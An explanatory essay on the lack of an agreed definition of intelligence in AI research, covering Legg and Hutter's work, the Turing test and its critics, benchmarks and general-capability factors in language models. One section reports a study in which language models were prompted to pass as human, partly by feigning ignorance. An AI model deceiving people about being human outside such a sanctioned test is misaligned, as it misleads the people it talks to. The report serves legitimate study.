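# Why AI researchers have avoided defining intelligence, and the foundation offered by universal AI

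## What it means to say AI avoided the concept of intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things people do by thinking, such as playing chess, proving theorems or holding a conversation. The field has no agreed definition of intelligence. Some researchers find this embarrassing, while others consider it harmless. A small group has tried to define intelligence mathematically. The best-known result is universal AI, a theory of agents that act optimally when all they know about their environment is that a computer program could describe it.

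In the preface to his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Shane Legg (2008) called it amazing how rarely books and papers on AI discuss what intelligence is or what the field is trying to achieve. When researchers do raise the matter, he wrote, they usually mention the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges who converse with it by typed text cannot tell it from a person. They add that intelligence is poorly defined and move on to algorithms "that presumably have this mysterious quality". Legg wrote the thesis at IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano in Switzerland, under Marcus Hutter, who had founded universal AI in the late 1990s. The two went on to derive a formal definition of intelligence from universal AI.

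### Seventy-one definitions

AI researchers use the word "intelligence" constantly, and many have defined it in a sentence, so the complaint is false if taken literally. John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first reasoning programs, took it to mean behaviour that suits a system's ends and adapts to the demands of its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity. The roboticist James Albus defined it as the ability to act appropriately in an uncertain environment, where an appropriate action is one that raises the probability of success. David Fogel, known for his work on evolutionary algorithms, called a system intelligent if it generates adaptive behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments.

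Legg and Hutter (2007) reprint all four in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*. They describe their list of 70-odd definitions as the largest they know of. A count gives 71: 16 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and other reference works, 2 from statements by professional groups (one with 52 expert signatories), 35 from psychologists, and 18 from AI researchers, including one of Legg and Hutter's own.

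AI researchers' definitions make up a quarter of the list, more than the complaint might suggest. Their dates fit the complaint better: the oldest, Newell and Simon's, is from 1976, Marvin Minsky's "ability to solve hard problems" is from 1985, and nearly all the rest are from 1991 or later. But Legg and Hutter gathered the definitions they happened to come across, and their source for McCarthy, who had been in the field from the start, is a web page from 2004. Their list therefore cannot show when researchers began to define the word, or how many never did.

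The listed definitions of intelligence have a good deal in common. Ten of the 18 AI definitions explicitly mention goals or ends. Across the whole list, Legg and Hutter find that a few features recur: intelligence belongs to an individual that interacts with an environment, it has to do with success at some objective, and it depends on how well the individual adapts when objectives and environments change. They used these features to define intelligence informally as how well an agent can achieve goals across many different environments.

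Legg and Hutter (2007) show what one-sentence definitions of intelligence lack by testing them on hard cases in *Universal Intelligence*, their main paper on the subject. The psychologist Lewis Terman equated intelligence with abstract thinking, which then needs its own definition. V. A. C. Henmon included knowledge possessed, which leaves unexplained why a library is not intelligent. Herbert Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity" raises the question of whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns quickly but the adult makes fewer mistakes, so the answer depends on how much time an agent gets to learn before its performance is judged.

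The AI definitions can be examined in the same way. McCarthy's definition leaves open which goals count, how many of them an agent must be able to achieve, and how to weigh success at one against failure at another. Answering these questions takes sustained analysis, and Legg found little of it in the AI literature. His complaint about this lack of analysis is plausible, but it would be wrong to claim that nobody ever offered a definition.

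### How widespread the silence is

Legg and Hutter (2007) support the complaint in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*. Reviews of the Turing test and its variants existed, but as far as they knew, nobody had published a general survey of definitions and tests of machine intelligence before theirs. Their survey covers text compression, language measures borrowed from the study of children, competitive games, batteries of IQ tests and problems generated by an algorithm. One of the tests, José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, is based on formal complexity theory, and people had already taken it with sensible results. This work was sustained but scattered, and Legg and Hutter conclude that the community had by and large ignored it.

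They judged that few researchers knew of anything beyond the Turing test, but they reported no poll or count of textbooks. They also had their own definition to offer, which gave them a reason to see a gap. The lack of a published survey is better evidence, since anyone could have refuted them by pointing to one. Even so, the absence of a review article by 2007 shows only that the topic was neglected, and individual researchers may still have had considered views.

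In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) report a survey of opinion with complete answers from 303 researchers in language processing, machine learning, cognitive science, neuroscience and neighbouring fields, collected between November 2024 and January 2025. They too state that most papers do not define intelligence, and they too give no count of papers. Of the respondents, 62% did not believe that any test measures intelligence adequately. When asked about their research goals, with several answers allowed, 72.5% chose adding to scientific knowledge, 58.1% chose practically useful technology, and only 16.2% chose intelligent technology.

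The last figure may explain much of the silence about what intelligence is. Most people who work on these systems may not be trying to produce intelligence, so they have little obligation to define it. Højer and colleagues point out that the figure may even be too high for the field as a whole, because people interested in intelligence were more likely to volunteer. Their sample was also mostly academic and mostly Western.

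The respondents agreed to a surprising extent when given a list of criteria. About 86% picked generalisation, and about 83% each picked adaptability and reasoning, whatever their field or career stage. Only 55% picked goal achievement, although McCarthy, Albus and Legg emphasise goals. However, choosing criteria from one-line descriptions does not amount to analysing the concept. Another 86 people left the questionnaire incomplete, many right after the questions about their background. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that even interested researchers find it hard to specify what they mean. They may be right, but people abandon online questionnaires for many reasons.

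The complaint that AI researchers avoid defining intelligence is now least accurate for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system that can perform a wide range of tasks, mostly measured against humans. There are now many proposed definitions of AGI, but they disagree. One of them, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), has 33 authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that OpenAI's influential definition concerns outperforming humans at economically valuable work and, unlike several others, does not explicitly stress generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) goes further and treats the concept as contested rather than immature, because the same system can count as AGI under one reading and fail under another.

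### Definitions, tests and scores

Much of the argument about intelligence fails to distinguish a definition of intelligence from a test, which is a procedure for estimating how much intelligence a system has. The psychologist Edwin Boring deliberately merged the two in 1923, when he defined intelligence as what intelligence tests measure.

When testing humans, merging the concept of intelligence with the test causes fewer problems than one might think. Standard tests give stable scores that predict academic performance, whatever it is that they measure. Animals have no academic performance to predict, so a test for them would need a different check. Legg remarks that if the check were survival or number of offspring, bacteria would rank as the most intelligent life on Earth. Anyone who rejects that result is relying on an idea of intelligence that did not come from the test.

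An intelligence quotient (IQ) is a relative score. William Stern introduced it in 1912 as a child's mental age divided by actual age, times 100, so a 10-year-old who performed like a normal 12-year-old scored 120. Testers today fit raw scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, commonly in the United States, a standard deviation of 15. A score of 115 therefore places a person one standard deviation above the average of some reference group, but doesn't measure an absolute amount of intelligence. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure because machines have no stable reference group. Some machines outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the average would shift with every advance in technology.

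The g factor also comes from comparing people. Scores on quite different mental tests are positively correlated, so someone who does well at verbal reasoning will, on average, also do better than others at spatial puzzles. The psychologist Charles Spearman inferred a general factor, g, from such correlations, and some of his successors define intelligence as g. But the correlations describe a human population. A program that plays superb chess but cannot read a sentence does not fit the human pattern, and a factor extracted from people's scores may not mean anything for machines.

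Chess is also the standard example of the difference between narrow and general systems. Legg and Hutter observe that if someone changed the rules, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would be useless until its engineers reworked it. A general system can handle tasks nobody prepared it for, and Deep Blue is narrow because it can't.

### Agents, environments and rewards

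Comparing a person, a dog and a program on one scale requires a description that fits all three. Legg and Hutter take their description from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and error. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. At each step the agent also receives a number from the environment, called the reward, and its goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

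Their example is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round someone tosses both coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins, a reward of one dollar, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the environment is everything that tosses coins and pays out. With fair coins, exactly one head turns up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so always guessing one earns an average of 50 cents a round, compared with 25 cents for always guessing zero or two.

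Now suppose the coins are biased and each lands heads with probability *p*. Guessing two wins with probability *p*², and guessing one wins with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so two becomes the better guess once *p* exceeds two thirds. The agent does not know *p*, so it has to notice from the results that the coins are probably biased and then change its guess. This learning is a small example of the adaptation referred to in the definitions above.

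The reward signal conveys a task without language, which a machine cannot be assumed to understand. Dog trainers use treats for the same reason. In a narrow sense the agent's goal never changes, since it always seeks more reward, but the designer of the environment can attach the reward to winning a game or solving a puzzle. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a low score may therefore mean either that the agent could not do the task or only that it had not yet worked out what the task was.

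### Grounds for leaving the concept alone

Researchers who decline to define intelligence may still have a conception of it. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) argue that these conceptions are largely implicit and show in the choice of methods. Those they call realists take intelligence to be a single capacity by which any two systems can be compared. Pluralists see many capacities, each tied to its own context, with no common scale. When larger models improve across many tasks at once, a realist is inclined to see progress towards general intelligence, while a pluralist sees a collection of separate improvements. Since they interpret the same data differently, more data of the same kind may not settle their disagreement.

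One principled reason to leave intelligence undefined is pluralism, the view that there is no single thing to define. A more practical argument, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that a good test or a hard task gives researchers all the direction they need. Social explanations include psychology's disputes about intelligence, which have touched on race, sex and class. Legg notes that many people concluded it was wise to avoid the subject. Another is AI's own history of failed promises and lost funding, which made ambitious claims about machine intelligence risky.

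Legg and Hutter reject the reluctance to define intelligence, whatever its source. They call ignoring such a fundamental question a serious mistake because, they argue, every science relies on basic definitions to build its theories and measure its progress. One can accept this argument and still doubt that their own definition is objective or that it captures intelligence. Others would reject the argument and hold that research gets along well enough without a definition.

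## The view that a test or a task can stand in for a definition

The case for working without a definition begins with Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing opens with the question "Can machines think?" and admits that one ought to start by defining "machine" and "think", but he declines to. If the definitions followed normal usage, he argues, an opinion poll would settle the question, which he finds absurd. So he replaces the original question with one he considers closely related and much less ambiguous. His objection doesn't apply to a technical definition that departs from everyday usage, like the one Legg and Hutter later proposed, but he doesn't discuss that option.

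### The imitation game

The new question concerns a game with three players. A man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator, who cannot see or hear them and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later in the paper the machine's opponent is a man, and most readers have taken the game to be about telling a machine from a human of either sex.

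Typing removes looks and voice from the contest, and the questions can be about almost anything. Turing's samples include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the player declines, and a chess position, in which the player finds mate after 15 seconds. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the player waits half a minute and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the error there, but he later says that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

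Turing saw that the imitation game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still be unable to pass for a person. Turing called this objection very strong, and answered only that nobody need worry about it if some machine does play well. Success in the game is therefore meant to be good evidence of thinking, but failure does not show that a machine cannot think. The game cannot serve as a definition of thinking, because a definition would also have to cover thinking machines that fail.

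Turing's most persuasive argument is his reply to the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answers that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. People avoid the problem with a "polite convention" that everyone thinks. Examiners use an oral examination, which is the imitation game with one player removed, to find out whether a student understands a subject or has merely memorised it. Nobody asks them to define understanding first. Anyone who demands a definition before crediting a machine therefore needs to explain why they don't demand one for people. John Searle and Ned Block later tried to give a reason, arguing that a machine could carry on a conversation without understanding or intelligence.

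Turing dismissed the original question, whether machines can think, as "too meaningless to deserve discussion", yet he expected that by the end of the century people would speak of thinking machines without expecting to be contradicted. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

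None of this defines intelligence, though many readers have treated it as a definition. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* blames commentators for renaming the game a test and reading it as an operational definition, which explains a term by a procedure for detecting the thing it names. Turing himself wrote of "our test" in the reply to Jefferson and elsewhere of "our criterion for 'thinking'", contrary to the essay's claim that he was always careful to call it a game. But he claimed only to offer a useful criterion, and a criterion can be useful without giving the meaning of a word.

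### Submarines and rational agents

Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, thought even the test Turing offered in place of a definition was a distraction. In a conference address, *The threats to computing science* (Dijkstra, 1984), he listed Turing among the founders who had confused the young field. Turing had looked for criteria to settle whether machines can think, a question Dijkstra considered "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim".

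He made the remark in passing and did not argue for it, but the argument is easy to reconstruct. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but do not usually say that submarines swim. Someone who knows a submarine's speed, range and diving depth knows what it can do in the water, and learning whether it "swims" would add only a fact about English. If "intelligent" works the same way, researchers lose nothing by leaving the word undefined.

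The comparison with asking whether a submarine swims holds only if the abilities are already known and only the word is in dispute. A program's abilities often aren't known. People who ask whether it is intelligent may want to know how it will cope with problems nobody has yet given it, and they can't learn that from a list of its past successes.

The field's standard textbook takes a less dismissive line. Russell and Norvig, in the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, sort conceptions of AI by two choices. One can aim at human performance or at an ideal standard called rationality, and one can look at thought or at behaviour. That gives a grid of four approaches:

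| | Human standard | Rational standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Thought** | Model how people reason, and check the model against experiments | Draw correct conclusions by the laws of logic, later extended with probability |
| **Behaviour** | Pass the Turing test | Act so as to get the best outcome, or the best expected outcome under uncertainty |

They favour rational behaviour for two reasons. First, it is more general than correct reasoning, which is only one way of acting well. A person who snatches a hand off a hot stove does better than one who stops to deliberate. Second, it suits scientific work because rationality has a precise mathematical standard. Designers can often derive from that standard an agent that provably meets it, which is largely impossible when the aim is to copy people.

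Russell and Norvig do define intelligence, as rationality, and they describe this definition as abstract and formal. But it is incomplete, because the right action depends on an objective that the designer supplies. This suits researchers who would rather work on a particular task. A chess program and a route planner can each be rational about its own objective, but the definition, like McCarthy's, gives no way to compare their intelligence. Perfect rationality also takes too much computation to achieve in complicated environments, as Russell and Norvig acknowledge, so they treat it as a starting point and add a theory of acting well with limited time.

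Their account of the field's history supports the practical attitude. They report that the rational-agent approach has prevailed for most of that history and that AI researchers have put little effort into passing the Turing test. They compare the test to requiring aircraft to fly so much like pigeons that they fool real pigeons.

AI100's *Defining AI*, a section of the 2016 report by a Stanford-based study panel, goes further and says that having no exact definition of AI on which everyone agrees "probably has helped the field to grow". In the panel's account, researchers had a rough sense of direction and got on with the work. The panel offers no evidence that this helped, such as a comparison with a field that defined its subject early, and its claim concerns the word "AI" more than the word "intelligence". The panel still considers a definition important, and borrows one from the computer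 scientist Nils Nilsson, who took intelligence to be what lets an entity function appropriately and with foresight in its environment.

The panel's guess still has some merit, because a definition adopted early would probably have favoured the methods then in fashion. *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (Hayes and Ford, 1995) describes a long struggle in machine translation between programs that represented meaning explicitly and programs that applied statistics to large bodies of text. People called only the first kind AI. Hayes and Ford thought that this distinction made no scientific or technological sense, and that anyone who wants a good translator should try whatever seems plausible. A definition of AI that required explicit representation of meaning would have excluded today's language models, which learn from statistical patterns in text.

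### Benchmarks and the AI effect

Researchers who use a benchmark rarely have to argue, as Turing did, that their replacement for the original question is a fair one. A benchmark is a fixed collection of problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Russell and Norvig point out that an artificial task such as chess comes with its objective built in, and a benchmark supplies an objective for tasks like translation or recognising objects in photographs. Once someone has chosen the problems and the scoring rule, rival groups can compare their systems without discussing what the ability is, and a higher score counts as progress.

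This arrangement doesn't require anyone to believe that the score measures intelligence. Most of the researchers Højer and colleagues surveyed doubted that any test measures it adequately. A translation benchmark is a good target for somebody who wants better translations. Problems arise when people treat the score as a sign of intelligence, because it tends to stop being a useful sign once a machine scores well.

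AI100 describes an "AI effect", in which people get used to a new technology produced by AI researchers and then no longer consider it AI. The computer scientist Larry Tesler suggested defining AI as the part of computer science where things don't work properly yet. The pattern is older than computers. Hardly anyone now thinks a calculator is intelligent, but Hayes and Ford recount that Pascal's mechanical calculator astonished European academics because arithmetic was an intellectual skill that few people had, and that rapid mental calculation still counted as a talent during the Second World War.

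Chess is the usual example of a task used in place of a definition. Turing included a chess problem among his sample questions, and beating strong players once seemed a natural goal for anyone trying to build a thinking machine. When Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, few people concluded that it was intelligent, and many decided instead that chess required less intelligence than they had thought.

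Chess lost its value as evidence of wider ability when Deep Blue's engineers separated the skill from the abilities that usually accompany it. A person who plays good chess can also hold a conversation, learn a new game and find the way home, so in people chess is a reasonable sign of wider ability. Deep Blue could do none of these other things, and people could not have known beforehand how far such a separation was possible. This explains at least part of the retreat from chess as a test better than the view that the judges unfairly changed the standard after the machine met it.

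This explanation is awkward for those who want a task to replace the definition, because saying that Deep Blue lacked something requires an idea of what it lacked, and that idea can't come from chess. AI100 avoids this difficulty by putting everything on one spectrum. In the panel's view, a calculator differs from a brain in scale, speed, autonomy and generality, but is still slightly intelligent. This position is consistent, but it depends on Nilsson's definition, which the panel has adopted.

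### The argument that the test misled researchers

Hayes and Ford wanted the Turing test moved "from the textbooks to the history books". Their first objection is that it is a badly designed experiment, because it succeeds when the interrogator detects no difference. Psychology students learn early to avoid such designs, since a more careful observer might have detected something. If the interrogator finds no difference, either the machine is intelligent or the interrogator asked the wrong questions. Telling which requires knowing the right questions, and this brings back the problem Turing had hoped to avoid.

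The test also cannot measure partial progress. A player who is unconvincing in a tenth of what he says will nearly always lose, so a research group that has solved nine tenths of the problem scores about the same as one that has solved none of it. The competition also rewards the wrong skill, because the machine has to conceal any superhuman talent, watch the impression it is making and cast suspicion on its human opponent. Hayes and Ford call the result an "artificial con artist". They mention that one winner of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Turing's game, sometimes mistyped a word and then corrected it at human speed. In the same contest, some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-organised and informative paragraphs.

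Hayes and Ford also object more broadly that imitation is too narrow a goal. A dog would lose every imitation game, but dogs plainly have some intelligence, and a machine with a dog's abilities would be useful. People criticised expert systems, programs that apply specialist knowledge, for working only in their intended domain, though this is not considered a fault in most machines. Hayes and Ford compare the pursuit of imitation to early aviation, when inventors copied flapping wings and feathers without knowing how birds stayed up. Engineers such as the Wright brothers made progress by treating lift, power and control as separate problems and solving them by any means available. Their theory later helped explain how birds fly.

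It is less certain how much harm the test did. Hayes and Ford quote a 1993 textbook that defines AI as the attempt to build a system that can pass the test, and a 1994 magazine article that calls the field a backwater because no program could converse convincingly. These quotations show that the idea had influence, but not that many researchers spent their careers on imitation. Russell and Norvig remark that little effort went into the test, which suggests that few did.

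The aviation comparison is also a weaker argument against definitions than against imitation. The Wright brothers did not need a definition of flight because anyone could see whether their machine was in the air, but no one can see in the same way whether a program is intelligent. Hayes and Ford reject Turing's test, but like him they are willing to proceed without defining intelligence. They describe AI as the engineering of cognition, expect the meaning of "cognitive" to shift as the science develops, and say that this ultimately does not matter.

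### Two machines that passed

By 2025 a machine could pass the Turing test in its classic three-player form. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays participants in studies. In each round, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The study included 1,023 games after exclusions.

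The machines were three language models (GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1-405B and GPT-4o) and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. All the language models were told to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also had the persona of a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, rarely writes more than a few words and does not pretend to know much. The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human.

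| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2 | 75.5 | 73 |
| LLaMa with persona | 45.4 | 64.7 | 56 |
| LLaMa without persona | 26.4 | 47.1 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7 | 42.1 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18.3 | 27.4 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 16.7 | 25.4 | 21 |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, the rate expected from guessing. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed in both groups with the persona, but neither passed among the undergraduates without it. ELIZA was included to check whether interrogators could detect a machine, and they usually caught it, so they were not just guessing. Turing's forecast was easier to meet, since a machine had to win only 30% of the time. On the pooled figures, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did that even without the persona, and ELIZA came within seven points.

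Turing had considered this result worth predicting half a century ahead, but it did little to settle whether the machines were intelligent. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and they often cited style or the flow of conversation to explain their verdicts. Ignorance helped a player look human. One of the reasons most often associated with correct verdicts was that the person had not known something an AI would know. GPT-4.5 gained 37 percentage points when prompted, among other things, to know less and write less, a strategy close to that of the con artist Hayes and Ford had described. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and does not measure intelligence directly. They add that style alone cannot explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than the real person it was competing against.

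If interrogators could not tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they should have chosen it about half the time, not 73% of the time. They evidently noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) made a similar objection about an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen, arguing that by the logic of the test a machine should never do better than 50%.

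### Calls for a better test

Defenders of the Turing test reply that most of these criticisms apply to badly run versions of it. Shieber (1993), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, had already argued that the design of the Loebner Prize prevented any useful outcome, and he looked for alternatives. Harnad (1992), in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, defended indistinguishability from a person as a scientific criterion, and on this view the aim of the game was never to fool a stranger for five minutes.

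In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) explained how demanding a rigorous version of the Turing test could be. Over a lifetime, people build up a network of associations that they are mostly unaware of. An interrogator can probe this network with questions that no one answers by conscious reasoning, and French held that no computer without human experience of the world could pass. He may have made the test too good at detecting humans, since by his own account the questions can reveal even physical differences between the players. A machine could fail because it had never had a body. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, French (2012) later argued that computers should interact with people and stop trying to imitate them.

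Stricter tests give different results. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could and, where he left none, applied scientific standards. Only one of their participants mistook the language model for a person, and they call it premature to claim that such models have passed. This result may not conflict with Jones and Bergen's, because they class the model tested here among older systems. They also defend the Turing test as a supplement to benchmarks. Most benchmarks are narrow and never change, so a high score may reflect memorised answers, whereas an interrogator can follow up on a weak reply.

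Hayes and Ford would ask how anyone can tell that one test is better than another without knowing what it should measure. The defenders can answer that testers fix particular faults as they find them. Jones and Bergen suggest longer conversations, expert interrogators and rewards for correct verdicts, none of which requires a definition of intelligence. Oral examiners similarly ask the next student harder questions after one passes by only memorising the answers.

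## The view that intelligence is not one thing

Researchers who use a test in place of a definition usually assume that "intelligence" refers to something, even if they would rather not say what. Other people doubt this. Some think the word covers many abilities that have little in common, so nobody should expect a single definition to fit them. Others object to the word because it has been used to rank people by race, sex and class. Someone could accept either argument without the other.

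### Suitcase words

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, called terms like "intelligence" and "consciousness" suitcase words because people pack many different things into them. Remembering a face, planning a journey and noticing an analogy may depend on quite separate mechanisms. If so, researchers will make no progress on how intelligence works until somebody separates the abilities the word covers, and after that they will have little use for the word.

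In his 1980s book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky made the more radical suggestion that "intelligence" is a name for whichever of our problem-solving processes we do not yet understand. He compared it to the unexplored regions of Africa, which disappear once somebody explores them. This fits the AI effect well, especially in the case of chess.

But this suggestion implies that the same chess program would be intelligent to a spectator and unintelligent to its programmer, although it plays the same moves for both. Learning how a machine solves problems doesn't seem to make it less intelligent, just as learning how a muscle contracts doesn't make the muscle weaker. Minsky's remark seems right about how people use the word "intelligence", but it doesn't show that the word refers to nothing.

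The suitcase argument is harder to dismiss, because it depends on whether the abilities we call intelligence are related. Psychologists have studied this in people for over a century. In 1938 Louis Thurstone analysed students' scores on several dozen tests and proposed seven primary mental abilities in place of Charles Spearman's general factor, g. They were verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial visualisation, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. Howard Gardner went further in 1983 and proposed multiple intelligences, including musical, bodily and social ones. Oldenburg and colleagues connect his theory with the pluralism they find in AI research.

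One objection to this view is that scores on different mental tests correlate, and Thurstone later accepted a general factor behind his seven abilities. Defenders of Gardner can answer that most mental tests are written puzzles, which require the same verbal and logical skills whatever they are supposed to measure. Statistics alone cannot settle the dispute, because the same correlations could have more than one explanation.

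Two different accounts of mental ability can fit the same test correlations exactly. Suppose two verbal tests correlate with each other at 0.6, two spatial tests do the same, and any verbal test correlates with any spatial test at 0.3. One analyst can posit a general ability that accounts for 30% of the variation in every score, plus a verbal and a spatial ability that each account for another 30% in their own pair of tests. Another analyst can leave out the general ability and posit a verbal and a spatial ability that each account for 60% of the variation in their own tests and correlate with each other at 0.5. The first account gives correlations of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 within a pair and 0.3 between pairs. The second gives 0.6 within a pair and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 between pairs.

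The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that positive correlations between test scores do not require a general ability. If each test draws on a random half of a large stock of small, independent abilities, any two tests will share about a quarter of the stock, which is half of what each test uses, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5. A theory of many abilities has to explain why test scores correlate, but it can do so in this way.

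### A general factor in language models

The same methods work on language models if one treats each model as a person taking a set of tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how the same models rank on different benchmarks. The median rank correlation across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that the models come in the same order on both and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

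This agreement is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks to place models on one scale. No benchmark stays useful for long, because models eventually score close to the maximum. Epoch AI therefore links old benchmarks to new ones through models tested on several, and uses these overlaps to estimate each benchmark's difficulty. A model gets a higher index value for doing well on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI calls the value by itself "an abstract number", so it also publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

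Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay written after the release of Google's Gemini 3, examines how much of the variation in benchmark scores a single dimension can explain. It uses principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and ranged only from 0.19 to 0.30, so a model scores high on this component by doing well on nearly every benchmark.

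The second component only just exceeded what random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer over many steps, and weak at vision and very advanced mathematics. A colleague of the essay's author looked at the pattern and said "it's Claude", and the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic.

The essay offers two explanations for the dominance of the first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that take separate work to improve, and developers do that work because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The author takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent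 world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

Mixing ages or generations in a comparison can also produce a large general factor. Among schoolchildren aged 6 to 16, shoe size correlates with vocabulary and arithmetic because older children have bigger feet and know more. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age. Comparisons of language models often mix generations, and Epoch AI warns that this raises the correlations between tests. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models so far apart in time in the same order.

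The results also depend on the analyst's choices. Not every model has been tested on every benchmark, and the essay fills the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are. Other analysts disagree about the number of factors. In 2023 David Ilić found a single general factor in language models' scores, while Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

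Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares Epoch's index to IQ and objects to treating its intervals as amounts of ability. A rise from 115 to 130 in IQ is not really the same increase as a rise from 85 to 100, and the spacing of Epoch's scale likewise depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. Lewis adds that a tendency to score well on benchmarks is related to capability but not identical to it.

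Even if the deep explanation were correct, the index would not define intelligence. It summarises performance on benchmarks that people selected because they already thought them worth passing, and a different selection could produce a different first component. It also can't be applied to a dog, which cannot take the benchmarks. The correlations are evidence that language models' abilities improve together, at least under current methods of training. Someone who wants to call the common factor intelligence still has to explain what it is and why it should count as intelligence.

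### Realists and pluralists

Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate the pluralist view with the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. In a forest this method would fail badly, and an animal that steers by landmarks would do far better. Each animal navigates well in its own surroundings, and pluralists conclude that the two cannot be ranked on a common scale.

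Realists reply that both animals approximately solve the same problem of finding a good route under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that this problem exists only for the human observer, and that ants merely follow chemical gradients, which happened to help their ancestors survive. The claim about gradients hardly fits the desert ant, which the same paper describes as measuring distance and direction.

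The ant poses little difficulty for Legg and Hutter, because their definition gives a low score to an animal that navigates superbly in the desert and poorly elsewhere. Pluralists need the stronger claim that successes in different environments cannot be meaningfully added together. Oldenburg and colleagues class Legg and Hutter's measure as realist because it adds these successes. But anyone who says that a crow is cleverer than a pigeon is already making a rough comparison of this kind, and pluralists have to explain why so many such judgements seem reasonable.

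Oldenburg and colleagues also point out a drawback of pluralism. If we may judge an animal only in the surroundings it evolved for, every surviving species counts as intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists may do better to study other properties, such as how dangerous to others, efficient or innovative a system is. A regulator who only wants to know whether a system is dangerous might not need the concept of intelligence.

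Researchers can also combine the two views, believing that a single process underlies all intelligence but testing one domain at a time because no universal test is feasible. The split is easiest to see in reactions to new systems. In 2023, Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft took GPT-4's competence in many fields as a sign of early AGI. Melanie Mitchell had already warned in 2021 against treating narrow successes as first steps towards general intelligence. She cited the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

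### Whether human intelligence is general

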